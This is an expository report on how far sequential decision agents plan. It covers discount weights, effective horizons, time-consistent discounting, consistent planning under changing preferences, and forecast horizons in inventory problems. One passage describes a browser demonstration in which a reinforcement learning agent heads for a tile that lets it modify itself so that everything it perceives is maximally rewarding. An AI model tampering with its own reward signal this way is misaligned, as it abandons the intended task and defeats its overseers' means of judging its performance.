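# How far ahead a sequential decision agent should plan, and how its planning horizon is set

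## What a planning horizon is and how its length is measured

The planning horizon of a sequential decision agent is the number of future steps that affect its present choice. The *Planning Horizon* section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of a dog that turns round and runs when its owner calls, because a reward will follow shortly. The dog plausibly does nothing for a reward several months away, whereas people work now to get a holiday next year.

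Some agents look only a fixed number of steps ahead. Others give every future step some weight, but less to later steps, so they have no cutoff. For these agents, we can only measure how far ahead most of the weight lies, and the result depends on the measure we choose.

### The agent, its policy and the value of a policy

At every step the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well things are going. Its history is the record of all its actions, observations and rewards so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. A policy is a rule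 that gives the agent's action for every possible history. The agent's age, written k, is the number of steps it has taken, including the current one.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, use a much smaller world, in which someone eats either pizza or pasta every evening. The diner prefers pizza but dislikes having the same food twice in a row. Suppose the rewards are as follows:

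| Last night | Pizza tonight | Pasta tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Pasta | 1.0 | 0.1 |

This is a Markov decision process, meaning that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Here the state is last night's dish. For a diner who had pizza last night, only two policies are worth comparing. One is to eat pizza every night, for a reward of 0.6 each time. The other is to alternate, starting with pasta, for rewards of 0.5, 1.0, 0.5, 1.0 and so on.

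A diner who considers only tonight picks pizza, which scores 0.6 against 0.5 for pasta, and does the same every night after. A diner who considers two evenings together orders pasta tonight, because pasta followed by pizza totals 1.5, while pizza twice totals 1.2. The food and tastes are the same for both diners, who differ only in how far ahead they plan.

With no limit on the number of evenings, plain addition breaks down. Both policies have an infinite total, so the totals cannot rank them. The usual repair is to multiply the reward at step k by a discount weight γₖ and to require that the weights have a finite sum. Write Γₖ for the weight that remains from step k onward:

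Γₖ = γₖ + γₖ₊₁ + γₖ₊₂ + …

The value of a policy at step k is then the expected weighted sum of its future rewards, divided by Γₖ:

Vₖ = (γₖrₖ + γₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + γₖ₊₂rₖ₊₂ + …) / Γₖ

Dividing by Γₖ keeps the value between 0 and 1 whenever the rewards are in that range, so values at different ages can be compared. It doesn't affect which policy is best, because it scales the values of all policies equally. Under geometric discounting, each weight is γ times the one before. With γ = 0.95, the diner who eats pizza every night has a value of 0.6, and the one who alternates has a value of (0.5 + γ)/(1 + γ), or about 0.74.

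### Lifetime, planning horizon and lookahead depth

People use the word "horizon" for three lengths that need not agree.

An agent's lifetime is the number of steps it will exist. Often nobody knows this number beforehand. Hutter (2006) points out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that how long people let a system run tends to depend on how well it performs.

Strictly, an agent's planning horizon is how much of the future it values, which its discount weights determine. The weights can end at a set date, as with a diner who cares about every evening up to the thirtieth and none after it. Lattimore and Hutter call this a "fixed lifetime". They use "constant horizon" for weights that always cover the same distance ahead, such as tonight and the next six evenings. A constant horizon needs new weights each evening because the seven evenings it covers move forward by one.

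The lookahead depth is the number of steps a planning procedure computes, and it may be shorter than the planning horizon. In chess, for example, only the final result matters, but the tree of possible continuations grows too fast to search to the end of the game. A chess program therefore stops after some number of moves and assigns an estimated reward to the positions it has reached.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents a set of reinforcement learning agents that run in a web browser. Its Bayesian agent has one setting for the discount function, which determines how it values future rewards, and a separate one, m, for how many steps ahead it searches. (Aslanides calls m the planning horizon; this report calls it a lookahead depth.) In one demonstration, the agent explores a maze to find a tile that dispenses rewards. The maze also contains a tile that lets the agent modify itself, after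 which everything it perceives is maximally rewarding. The search depth determined when the agent headed for this second tile. With m = 6, it explored normally until the tile was within six steps, then went straight to it.

All three lengths can differ in the pizza example. Let the diner have 300 evenings to come and weights that shrink by γ = 0.95 a night, and let the diner work out two evenings at a time. The lifetime is 300, the lookahead depth is 2, and the planning horizon is something in between that still needs a definition. (Two evenings happen to be enough here to find the better policy. One would not be.)

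The textbook's own classification runs by the number of stages an agent considers when it plans:

- A non-planning agent considers none.
- A finite horizon planner considers a fixed number, like a doctor who has time for one test and then a treatment. If the number is one, the agent is "greedy" or "myopic".
- An indefinite horizon planner considers a finite number that it does not know in advance, like a traveller who plans as far as the destination and no further.
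- An infinite horizon planner expects to go on forever, like the module that keeps a legged robot from falling over.

A single number of stages describes an agent's planning horizon well as long as the agent can compute everything it cares about. When it can't, the number is ambiguous unless one specifies whether it refers to the weights or to the search.

### The effective horizon and the quasi-horizon

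If the weights never reach zero, then strictly speaking every future step affects the present choice. Hutter's way round this is to ask when half of the weight is gone. The effective horizon at step k is the smallest h for which

Γₖ₊ₕ ≤ ½ Γₖ

It is the smallest number of steps, counting the current one, that leaves at most half of the weight remaining now.

The one half in Hutter's definition is a convention. Leike allows any share ε and defines the effective horizon as the smallest h with Γₖ₊ₕ/Γₖ ≤ ε, so ε = ½ gives Hutter's horizon. Leike's ε is the share left over after the horizon, while Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, use the share p that the horizon captures. Their sum also runs from the present step t through step t + h, which makes h + 1 terms, so their horizon can be one step shorter.

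For geometric weights, the share remaining after h steps is γ to the power h, whatever the agent's age. Half of the weight is therefore gone after ln 2 / ln(1/γ) steps, rounded up. With γ = 0.95 this is 0.693/0.0513, or 13.5, so the effective horizon is 14 steps (13 by the count in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*). Covering 99% of the weight takes 90 steps. With γ = 0.99 the two figures are 69 and 459. Hutter abbreviates the effective horizon to ln γ⁻¹ in the introduction to his paper, but this is a different quantity, about 0.05 for γ = 0.95. The formula in his table, with ln 2 in the numerator, gives the number of steps.

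Hutter also defines a quasi-horizon, the remaining weight divided by the present weight, Γₖ/γₖ. This is the number of steps the remaining weight would last if every future step weighed as much as the present one. For geometric weights it equals 1/(1 − γ), which many people call "the horizon" of a discount factor.

| | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that hold half the weight | 14 | 69 |
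| Steps that hold 99% of the weight | 90 | 459 |
| Quasi-horizon | 20 | 100 |

Hutter says that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan farther than about 10 to 20 cycles ahead. This range fits the half-weight figure and the quasi-horizon, but the statement is loose, because about 36% of the weight lies beyond the twentieth step.

The dinner example shows how much a tail like that can matter. Alternating becomes better than ordering pizza every night once γ exceeds 0.25, so the diner orders pizza again at γ = 0.2 but pasta at γ = 0.3. Both values give an effective horizon of one step, since tonight alone holds 80% of the weight in the first case and 70% in the second. Two agents with the same effective horizon can therefore choose differently, because it only summarises the weights and rewards beyond it can change which option is best.

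With a small ε, the effective horizon tells an agent how many steps it needs to compute. Kim and Lee (2026) use it this way in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, for an agent that predicts its own future reward directly, without a model of its environment. Observing the full discounted sum would take forever, so the agent uses the sum over the first H steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step H can add at most the weight remaining there, so if H is the effective horizon for a share η, the shortened sum falls short of the full one by at most η. At γ = 0.95, ninety steps give the value of any policy to within 0.01.

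The shortened sum can only underestimate the full sum, because the omitted rewards cannot be negative. So if one policy beats another by more than η over the first H steps, it is also better over the whole future. If the gap is smaller than η, the shortened sum does not determine which policy is better.

### Five discount sequences compared

Hutter tabulates both measures for five kinds of weights. The entries for power and near-harmonic weights are approximations for large k, and a is any number above 0.

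| Weights | γₖ | Remaining weight Γₖ | Effective horizon | Quasi-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | 1 up to step m, then 0 | m − k + 1 | (m − k + 1)/2 | m − k + 1 |
| Geometric | γᵏ | γᵏ/(1 − γ) | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | 1/(1 − γ) |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | 1/k | k | k + 1 |
| Power | 1/k^(1+a) | 1/(a·k^a) | (2^(1/a) − 1)·k | k/a |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k·(ln k)²) | 1/ln k | k² | k·ln k |

Finite weights are equal for every step up to step m and zero after that. The quasi-horizon is then the number of steps left, and the effective horizon is half of it, so both shrink as the agent ages. A diner who cares about thirty evenings has an effective horizon of 15 on the first evening and 5 on the twenty-first, when ten evenings remain.

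Geometric weights give the same horizon at every age. The last two columns of that row don't depend on k, so an agent with γ = 0.95 has half its weight in the next 14 steps at both its first step and its ten-thousandth. Leike calls an effective horizon bounded if, for each share ε, there is a number of steps that it never exceeds at any age. The geometric horizon meets this condition.

With quadratic weights, the effective horizon equals the agent's age. At step 10, half of the remaining weight lies in the next 10 steps, and at step 1,000, half lies in the next 1,000. The weights are fixed, but they fall proportionally more slowly at later steps, so the horizon grows as the agent ages. Hutter remarks that people of age k years seem to plan their lives no more than perhaps k years ahead.

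Power discounting generalises this. The horizon still grows in proportion to age, by a multiple that depends on the exponent. The effective horizon is about k for a = 1, as with quadratic weights, and 3k for a = 0.5. For a = 0.1 it is 1,023k, while the quasi-horizon is only 10k. Near-harmonic weights fall so slowly that their sum is only just finite, and the effective horizon grows as the square of the agent's age. At step 100 it is roughly 10,000 steps, with a quasi-horizon of about 460.

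So the two measures are not interchangeable. For geometric weights with γ close to 1, their ratio stays at about 0.7, and it hardly matters which one a paper reports. When the weights have a long thin tail, the quasi-horizon can be a hundred times smaller than the other measure, because it depends only on the total weight and the weight of a single step, not on where the rest of the weight lies.

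The choice of share also matters more for such weights. Going from half of the weight to 99% of it makes a geometric horizon between six and seven times longer. At step k, the same change takes the horizon from k steps to 99k for quadratic weights, and from about k² to about k¹⁰⁰ for near-harmonic weights. At step 10, the latter is about 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Saying how many steps ahead an agent looks therefore means little under near-harmonic weights unless the share is also given.

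Leike's table also includes a case between geometric and power weights. With weights of e^(−√k)/√k, the effective horizon grows roughly as the square root of the agent's age, so it has no upper bound but becomes an ever smaller fraction of that age.

### A different quantity with the same name

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, use the term for something else, a measure of how hard an environment is to learn. They start from a simple procedure. From the present state it tries every sequence of k actions (k here is a search depth and has nothing to do with age), follows each with m runs of random actions to the end of the episode, averages the total rewards and takes the first action of the best sequence. Let A be the number of available actions and mₖ the smallest number of random runs that yields the optimal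 policy at least half of the time. Their effective horizon is the smallest value, over all depths k, of

k + log_A(mₖ)

It is roughly the depth of exhaustive search that the environment demands when random play scores the positions at the end of the search.

Laidlaw and colleagues' measure does not depend on discount weights. They set γ = 1 throughout, so all steps of an episode count equally. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, they bound their measure at 10.2, whereas Hutter's definition, applied to 50 equal weights, gives 25. The gap can be far wider, as in an environment they describe where every correct action earns a reward of 1 but the agent receives the total only at the end of the episode. The agent must value the last step to act well, yet their measure stays small however long the episode lasts, because random runs reach the end and so reveal the reward.

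## Planning to a fixed end or over a moving window, and why plans change

An agent that knows when it will stop can add up its rewards until then. If the last step is m, an agent at step k gives each of the m − k + 1 remaining rewards a weight of 1 and ignores everything after step m. Its planning horizon shrinks by one step each time it acts.

An agent that doesn't know when it will stop can instead plan over a moving window, always looking the same number of steps ahead. In some environments, this agent earns no reward because it keeps revising its plan.

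### A known end

If the end is known, the agent can find its best policy by working backwards. At the last step, m, only one reward is left, so the agent takes the action with the largest immediate reward. At step m − 1, it adds each action's immediate reward to the best total available afterwards and takes the action with the largest sum. It repeats this for each earlier step, back to the present.

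The best action therefore depends on how many steps remain. If the diner in the pizza example had pizza last night, they order pasta when two evenings are left but pizza when only one is left. The plan made on the first evening already includes both choices, so the diner is following it and hasn't changed their mind.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) accepts this rule as correct when m is known. A policy that has the highest total reward from step 1 to step m also has the highest total from any later step k to m, given what has happened so far. The rewards already received are the same for every continuation, so dropping them from the sum can't change which continuation is best.

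People rarely know m, and it partly depends on the policy, because they tend to keep a system running if it performs well. Hutter concludes that an agent often shouldn't delay good outputs for long if the delay improves them only slightly. But a plain sum of rewards gives the agent no reason to hurry, since a reward at step m counts as much as the same reward at step 1.

An example that Lattimore and Hutter devised for moving windows also shows this problem. An agent may stop once, at any step. Stopping at step k gives a reward of k/(k + 1), so the reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, and so on. All other steps give no reward. An agent with a known end at step 100 waits until then and receives 0.99. It could have received 0.90 at step 9, but it waits another 91 steps for an extra 0.09. If its operators switch it off at step 50, it gets nothing.

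Hutter's remedy is to give later rewards less weight. For example, geometric weights are appropriate if the agent survives each step with probability γ. Lattimore and Hutter also object to a fixed lifetime because one can't analyse how well the agent does in the long run if every reward after step m has a weight of zero.

### A moving window and the waiting example

An agent with a moving window of H steps gives weight 1 to the present step and the H − 1 steps after it, and weight 0 to all later steps. Nobody has to guess the agent's lifetime, and the amount of planning is the same at every step.

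In the dinner example this works well. A diner who looks two evenings ahead alternates pasta and pizza forever, which is the better policy.

It fails completely in the waiting example. At step 1, an agent whose window covers two steps can stop now for 1/2 or at the next step for 2/3, so it waits, intending to stop at step 2. At step 2 the window also covers step 3, so the agent can have 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next step, and it waits again. The later payment is always larger, because (k + 1)/(k + 2) exceeds k/(k + 1) for every k. The agent therefore never stops and never receives anything, even though the value of its plan rises at every step, from 2/3 to 3/4 to 4/5 and so on.

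A longer window doesn't help. An agent that sees a thousand steps ahead plans to stop at the thousandth, because the largest reward it can see is there, but one step later it postpones stopping by one step. A window of a single step does better than either, because the agent sees no larger reward to wait for and takes 1/2 immediately.

Geometric discounting avoids the problem. Seen from the first step, with γ = 0.9, the options are worth:

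- 0.5 for stopping at once
- 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 after one wait
- 0.81 × 3/4 = 0.6075 after two waits
- 0.729 × 4/5 = 0.583 after three waits

Further waits are worth less and less, so the agent plans to wait twice and then stop. At step 3, it compares 0.75 now with 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 at the next step, and it stops as planned. In general, it stops at the first step k for which k + 1 ≥ 1/√(1 − γ). This step is later when γ is closer to 1, but the agent always reaches it.

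| Rule | Stops at step | Reward received |
|---|---|---|
| Moving window of one step | 1 | 1/2 |
| Moving window of two steps or more | never | 0 |
| Known end at step 100 | 100 | 100/101 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 4 | 4/5 |

(An agent with weights of 1/k², counted from its start, stops at the first step.)

Lattimore and Hutter call the two-step agent's behaviour an example of the worst that can happen when an agent's plans are unstable. They add that programmers still use fixed-length windows for all kinds of problems, particularly two-player games, where a program typically searches a fixed number of moves ahead. Serious failures of this kind seem rare in such programs. They presume this is because most strategic games don't have rewards arranged like those in the waiting example, but they did not test this. A game program's window also only limits how far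 it searches, and the program usually estimates what lies beyond it.

The failure occurs only if the agent can put off a reward without losing anything within its window, and something slightly better always lies just outside the window. The dinner example doesn't meet the first condition, because a diner who puts off the better dish has to eat the worse one tonight.

### Weights that depend on age

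To compare such rules, Lattimore and Hutter let an agent use a separate list of weights at every age, and they call the whole collection a discount matrix. In this report, d(k, t) is the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at step t. Lattimore and Hutter write it as d with a superscript k and a subscript t.

The next table gives the weights at ages 1 and 2 for four rules. The last is hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to model people's choices. It gives a reward j steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κj), so a larger κ makes the agent more short-sighted. The table uses κ = 1.

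| Rule | Age | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known end at step 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | 2 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Moving window of two steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 2 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| | 2 | – | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| | 2 | – | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

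An agent planning to a known end gives each step from step 2 onward the same weight at age 2 as at age 1. The two-step agent changes its plan because its window moves, so step 3 has no weight at age 1 and full weight at age 2.

The geometric weights also change, but all by the same factor. Each is divided by 0.9 from age 1 to age 2, so the ratio of step 2's weight to step 3's stays 1 to 0.9. Under the hyperbolic weights, step 2 weighs 1.5 times as much as step 3 at age 1 but twice as much at age 2.

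That difference can reverse a choice. Suppose the hyperbolic agent can have either 0.6 at step 2 or 1 at step 3. At age 1 the options are worth 0.3 and 0.33, so it plans to wait for the larger reward. At age 2, although nothing has changed except that one step has passed, they are worth 0.6 and 0.5, so it takes the smaller reward.

### When plans stay stable

Lattimore and Hutter call a discount matrix time-consistent if, in every environment and after every history, the action that is best by the agent's current weights is also best by its weights at any earlier age. Their main theorem gives an exact test for this. A discount matrix is time-consistent if and only if, for each age k, there is a number αₖ such that

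d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for every step t from k onward

In other words, the weights at every age must be a rescaled copy of the first weights.

One direction of the proof is short. The value of a policy is a sum of expected rewards, each multiplied by its weight. If every weight at age k is αₖ times the original one, then the value of every policy is also αₖ times its original value. Since αₖ is positive, the ranking of the policies doesn't change, so the best plan stays the same.

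The other direction needs an environment in which any departure from rescaling makes the agent change its plan, and a choice between two rewards is enough. The agent can take a reward r₁ at step t₁ or a reward r₂ at step t₂, and gets nothing else. At age 1 it compares d(1, t₁)·r₁ with d(1, t₂)·r₂, and one can always choose the rewards so that these products are equal. If the ratio of the two weights is different at age k, the agent then strictly prefers one of the rewards, say the earlier one. Increasing the later reward by a small enough amount makes the agent plan at age 1 to wait for it, but at age k the agent still prefers the earlier reward, so it abandons its plan.

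So a time-consistent agent must keep the ratio between the weights of any two future steps the same at all ages. If steps 5 and 6 keep their ratio, and so do steps 6 and 7, then all three weights must have changed by the same factor. Continuing along the sequence gives a single αₖ for all remaining steps. (A step with zero weight at age 1 must keep zero weight, or a similar choice would expose the change.)

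The theorem requires stability in every environment, so a matrix that fails the test must cause trouble in at least one environment, but not necessarily in all of them. The two-step diner fails the test and never runs into difficulty. A designer who knows exactly which environment the agent will face could therefore use an inconsistent rule safely, after checking that nothing like the waiting example occurs there.

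The theorem also shows how to construct every stable rule. The agent assigns a weight to each of steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, and uses the same weights at every age, apart from rescaling. The weights can follow any pattern, as long as each is attached to a date and not to a distance from the present. A known end at step m is one case, with weights of 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards.

### Strotz's result

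The economist Robert Strotz had studied the narrower case of weights that depend only on distance from the present. Write w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on for the weights of rewards zero, one and two steps away. Step t is t − 1 steps away at age 1 and t − 2 steps away at age 2. By the theorem, stable plans require

wₜ₋₂ = α₂ · wₜ₋₁ for every t from 2 onward

Each weight is therefore the one before it divided by α₂. Setting w₀ = 1 and γ = 1/α₂ gives w₁ = γ, w₂ = γ² and, in general, wⱼ = γʲ. These are geometric weights. (Equal weights for all steps, with γ = 1, also pass the test, but their sum is infinite.)

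Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, reached this result in continuous time. He considered a consumer with a fixed stock to use up over a given period, who draws up the best plan today and is free to reconsider later. The consumer sticks to the plan if the weights shrink at a constant proportional rate, which Strotz called the "harmony case". He reasoned that a person who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 should face the same decision again in 1957, so the relative importance of the two years must be the same at both dates.

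In a more general treatment later in the paper, he gave the rescaling condition, which requires the discount function to be a positive multiple of a shifted copy of itself. Lattimore and Hutter dropped the assumption that the weights keep the same shape as the agent ages.

In Strotz's example, a person may value a glass of champagne next September 26 because of how far away that day is, or because it is their birthday. The weight they give it changes as the day approaches if it depends only on the distance, but not if it depends only on the date. Strotz remarked that earlier theories could ignore this difference because they treated the present as fixed. His proof that geometric discounting is the only consistent kind applies only to weights based on distance, a condition that summaries sometimes omit.

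Suppose a consumer has 110 units to use up over three periods, with hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, the best plan divides the stock in proportion to the weights, so the consumer plans to use 60, 30 and 20 units. After the first period, 50 units are left and the two remaining periods now have weights of 1 and 1/2. The consumer therefore uses 33.3 units instead of the planned 30, leaving only 16.7 for the last period. Strotz used the term "spendthrift" for a person who does this without noticing.

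Geometric weights at each age ensure consistent plans only if the discount factor also stays the same. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* examines agents that maximise a geometrically discounted sum at every step, with a factor that changes over time. If γ is 0.9 at one step and 0.5 at the next, the ratio between the weights of two neighbouring future steps changes from 1/0.9 to 1/0.5, and the agent may drop its plan as a hyperbolic agent would.

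Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, reproduced endless postponement in a simulated agent that knew its environment. At every step the agent could collect a reward of 4 or follow a path that gave no reward for five steps and 1,000 at the sixth. With geometric weights, the agent's actions always matched its plan from the step before, at every value of γ they tried. With hyperbolic weights and κ = 1.8, the agent planned at each of its 200 steps to take the small reward once more and then set out for the large one. It therefore never set out, and collected a total of 792 instead of the 33,000 available.

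The run illustrates the pattern well, but its κ of 1.8 doesn't fit the setup they describe. A reward of 1,000 five steps away has a discounted value of 1,000/(1 + 1.8 × 5) = 100, whereas six small rewards total 24 even without discounting, so the agent should have set out for the large reward immediately. They also report far-sighted behaviour for larger κ and short-sighted behaviour for smaller κ, the reverse of what their formula implies.

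### How much unstable plans can cost

Real planners rarely have perfectly consistent weights. Rounding errors alone can slightly change the ratios between them from one step to the next. More importantly, a program that searches only H steps ahead effectively sets all later weights to zero, and the cutoff moves forward as the program acts.

Lattimore and Hutter limit the damage with a bound on regret. Regret here is the loss of value, judged by the weights at age 1, when the agent acts on its current weights at every step instead of following its original plan. Let D(j, k) be the sum of the absolute differences between the weights at ages j and k, taken over all steps from the later of these ages onward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most

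ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t − 1, t)

where t is the first step from which the original plan has an expected value of no more than ε still to come. They omit the proof for lack of space. The bound means that tiny differences such as rounding errors can cause only a tiny loss, provided that they remain tiny when added up over all t steps. This proviso matters, since Lattimore and Hutter also construct a case in which the weights differ by the same small amount between any two ages and the regret comes close to the full sum.

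They conclude that cutting off a consistent set of weights does little harm if the cutoff is far enough away. For geometric weights, one can calculate how far. If the agent gives step t the weight γᵗ at every age but ignores steps that are H or more steps away, the only future weight that changes between age k and age k + 1 is that of step k + H, which comes into view. These changes add up to at most γ^(H+1)/(1 − γ), and the term D(1, t) adds at most the same amount. The total weight without a cutoff is γ/(1 − γ), so the regret is at most 2γᴴ times that total.

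For γ = 0.95, this bound is about 2% with a search of 90 steps. With a search of 14 steps, the effective horizon, it is 98%, which guarantees almost nothing. The bound covers the worst environment, though, and in others a much shorter search can be enough. In the waiting example with γ = 0.9, an agent that looks only two steps ahead compares 0.75 with 0.72 at step 3 and stops at the same step as an agent with the full horizon.

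With equal weights, lengthening the moving window doesn't shrink the differences, because the step that comes into view always has a weight of 1. For the two-step agent in the waiting example, the bound is 4, although the total reward over two steps can never exceed 2. The agent's actual regret is 2/3, the full reward it would have received by following its first plan.

### An agent that expects to change its mind

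So far, the agent has acted on each new plan as though it would stick to it. Strotz described two things that a person who expects their plans to change might do. One is precommitment, which means removing or penalizing future options so that the person keeps to today's plan. Strotz gave the example of having his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though he could have earned interest by being paid sooner. The other is "consistent planning", which means choosing the best plan among those the person will actually follow.

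He thought precommitment was the better strategy when the future is certain, because it secures the plan that looks best today. He argued that people make limited use of it because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and so are willing to give something up to keep their options open. An agent that is still learning about its environment has the same reason to be cautious about precommitting, because binding itself to today's plan prevents it from using what it learns tomorrow.

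Lattimore and Hutter treat consistent planning as a game in which each step has its own player. That player chooses only that step's action, but judges the whole sequence of rewards by the weights the agent uses at that age. Strotz had already described the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals".

They illustrate this with an agent that can take a reward of 4 now and finish, or take 1 now and continue. If it continues, it has a second choice:

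- a reward of 3 at step 2 and nothing afterwards
- a reward of 1 at step 2 and then 3 at step 3

At step 1, the agent gives weights of 2, 1 and 2 to the three steps. Finishing immediately is worth 8, continuing to the early 3 is worth 5, and continuing to the late 3 is worth 9, so the best plan is to wait for the late 3. But at step 2, the agent gives weights of 3 and 1 to steps 2 and 3. Taking the early 3 is now worth 9 and waiting for the late 3 is worth only 6, so the agent takes the early 3.

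An agent that doesn't foresee this continues, hoping for 9, and ends up with 5, while an agent that does foresee it knows it can't get 9, so it finishes at once and gets 8. This reasoning is called backward induction, which means working out what the last player will do, then what the player before will do given that, and so on back to the present. If the agent could bind itself at step 1, it would get 9 instead of 8, so it should be willing to give up as much as 1 unit of value for that ability.

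Backward induction leads to a subgame perfect equilibrium, a policy under which no player can gain, after any history, by changing only their own action. A game that goes on forever has no last player to start from, so it isn't obvious that an equilibrium exists. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one does if there are finitely many actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the expected value still to come under any policy eventually falls to zero.

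Their proof cuts the game off after some step, so that all later rewards are zero. Backward induction then gives an equilibrium for each cutoff. These equilibria may differ, but only finitely many actions are possible after each history, so infinitely many of the equilibria must agree on what to do at the first step. Of those, infinitely many must also agree on the second step, and so on. The choices they agree on make up a policy for the endless game. This policy is an equilibrium because rewards beyond a distant cutoff count for too little to make any player want to deviate.

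The policies in this proof may depend on the entire history. Bernheim and Ray (1986), in *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty*, point out that an equilibrium need not exist if the agent's decisions can depend only on its current state. A designer who wants a policy this simple therefore can't assume that such an equilibrium exists. They show that it does exist in finite-horizon problems when production is uncertain.

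The equilibrium can also be harder to calculate than it looks. Strotz proposed that a consistent planner replace the true weights with geometric ones that fall at the true weights' present rate. Pollak (1968), in *Consistent Planning*, showed that this solution is wrong in general. With logarithmic utility, a person who foresees every change of plan consumes exactly as much as one who foresees none.

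The three-period consumer above is a case of this. The consumer will split whatever is left after the first period two to one. Foresight can't change that split and, with logarithmic utility, gives no reason to change the first period's 60 units either. In continuous time the two solutions can differ widely. With hyperbolic weights, κ = 1 per year and ten years to go, the initial spending rate is 100% of the stock per year under Strotz's formula, while the correct rate is 42%.

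The waiting example has a different problem, which is that an agent that sees two steps has two equilibria. In the first, it stops at odd steps and waits at even steps, and in the second it does the opposite. If the next player will stop, waiting is better because the next payment is larger. If the next player will wait, stopping is better because nothing else within the window pays. The first equilibrium pays 1/2 at step 1, and the second pays 2/3 at step 2. By the same reasoning, a window of H steps has H equilibria, with payments from 1/2 to H/(H + 1).

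Any of these is better than waiting forever, so foresight does help the agent, provided that all the players expect the same equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player can choose the equilibrium because it moves first, and that it should wait to get the 2/3. But the second player could make the same argument. By waiting, it could try to switch to the odd equilibrium, which would pay 3/4 at step 3, and the third player could then do the same. If every player reasons like this, the agent waits forever again. Lattimore and Hutter note that there has been surprisingly little research on how such players would settle on one equilibrium, and they take this as another reason to use consistent weights.

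Lattimore and Hutter show that the equilibrium isn't always equivalent to ordinary planning with some other set of weights, so a designer can't always reproduce it by using different weights from the beginning. They add a second version of the three-step game in which the early reward is 1 instead of 3, and chance decides which version the agent faces. In the second version, the player at step 2 has no reason to give in, so the agent continues and gets the 9. In the original version, it finishes at once. No single set of weights gives both results. A planner that continues when the early reward is 1 would also continue when it is 3, because one of its later options has improved and none has become worse. The agent in the game finishes at once when the early reward is 3 because it expects that the larger reward would make it give in at step 2.

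None of this is necessary with consistent weights, because all the players rank the policies in the same way. The original plan, step-by-step replanning and any equilibrium therefore have the same value. The game also requires the agent to know its weights at every future age, which an agent with consistent weights never has to predict.

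## When a limited lookahead is long enough

An agent with consistent weights and a correct model still has to decide how many steps ahead to compute. A guarantee that covers every environment can require about 90 steps of lookahead at γ = 0.95, but the diner in the pizza example needs only two. In a particular environment, the agent can sometimes tell from what it has already computed that looking further won't change its next action.

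### Forecast horizons

A lookahead is long enough if, once the agent knows everything up to that depth, no information about later steps can change its first decision. In operations research, the mathematical study of how to run systems such as factories and warehouses, this depth is called a forecast horizon.

Take a workshop that uses a certain part. Every order costs 100, whatever its size, and arrives at once. Keeping a part in stock costs 1 per week. The workshop needs 20 parts in week 1, 60 in week 2, 30 in week 3 and 120 in week 4. Its best first order depends on how many weeks it considers:

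| Weeks considered | Best first order | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 160 |
| 3 | 110 | 220 |
| 4 | 110 | 320 |

The figures for three weeks already give the right order, but the workshop can't know that yet. If it needed only 20 parts in week 4, ordering 20 now and 110 in week 2 would cost 270, compared with 280 for a single large order.

The actual need in week 4 is 120 parts. Carrying them over from an earlier week would cost at least 120, while a new order costs 100, so the workshop will order in week 4 whatever happens later. It therefore has no reason to carry stock into that week and can plan the first three weeks on their own. The forecast horizon is four weeks, and the decision horizon, the period whose decisions that forecast fixes, is three weeks.

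This argument assumes the price of a part stays the same and the supplier can deliver any quantity. If the price were about to rise, the workshop might stock up in week 1 for months ahead, and the need in week 4 would no longer separate the early weeks from the later ones.

A forecast horizon is "strong" if it holds for every possible future and "weak" if it needs some assumption about the later data. If the workshop knew it would need more than 100 parts in week 4, the exact figures for the first three weeks would be enough, so three weeks is a weak horizon. Bes and Sethi (1988), in *Concepts of Forecast and Decision Horizons*, treat both kinds as cases of one conditional concept, develop the theory of when such horizons exist in discounted problems, and give procedures for computing them.

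To detect a forecast horizon, a planner solves the problem for one period, then two, then three, and so on, until a test shows that no possible continuation would change the first decision. Even a first decision that has stopped changing could change again when a later period is added. For ordering problems like the workshop's, *The development of planning horizon theory and the comparison of decision/forecast horizons* bases this test on a "regeneration set". A regeneration point is a period in which the best plan starts again with no stock, as in week 4. If every continuation has such a point among a few known periods (the regeneration set), and all of these periods lead to the same first order, the planner can stop. Federgruen and Tzur, in *Fast Solution and Detection of Minimal Forecast Horizons in Dynamic Programs*, give an algorithm that works forward in this way and finds the shortest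 forecast horizon.

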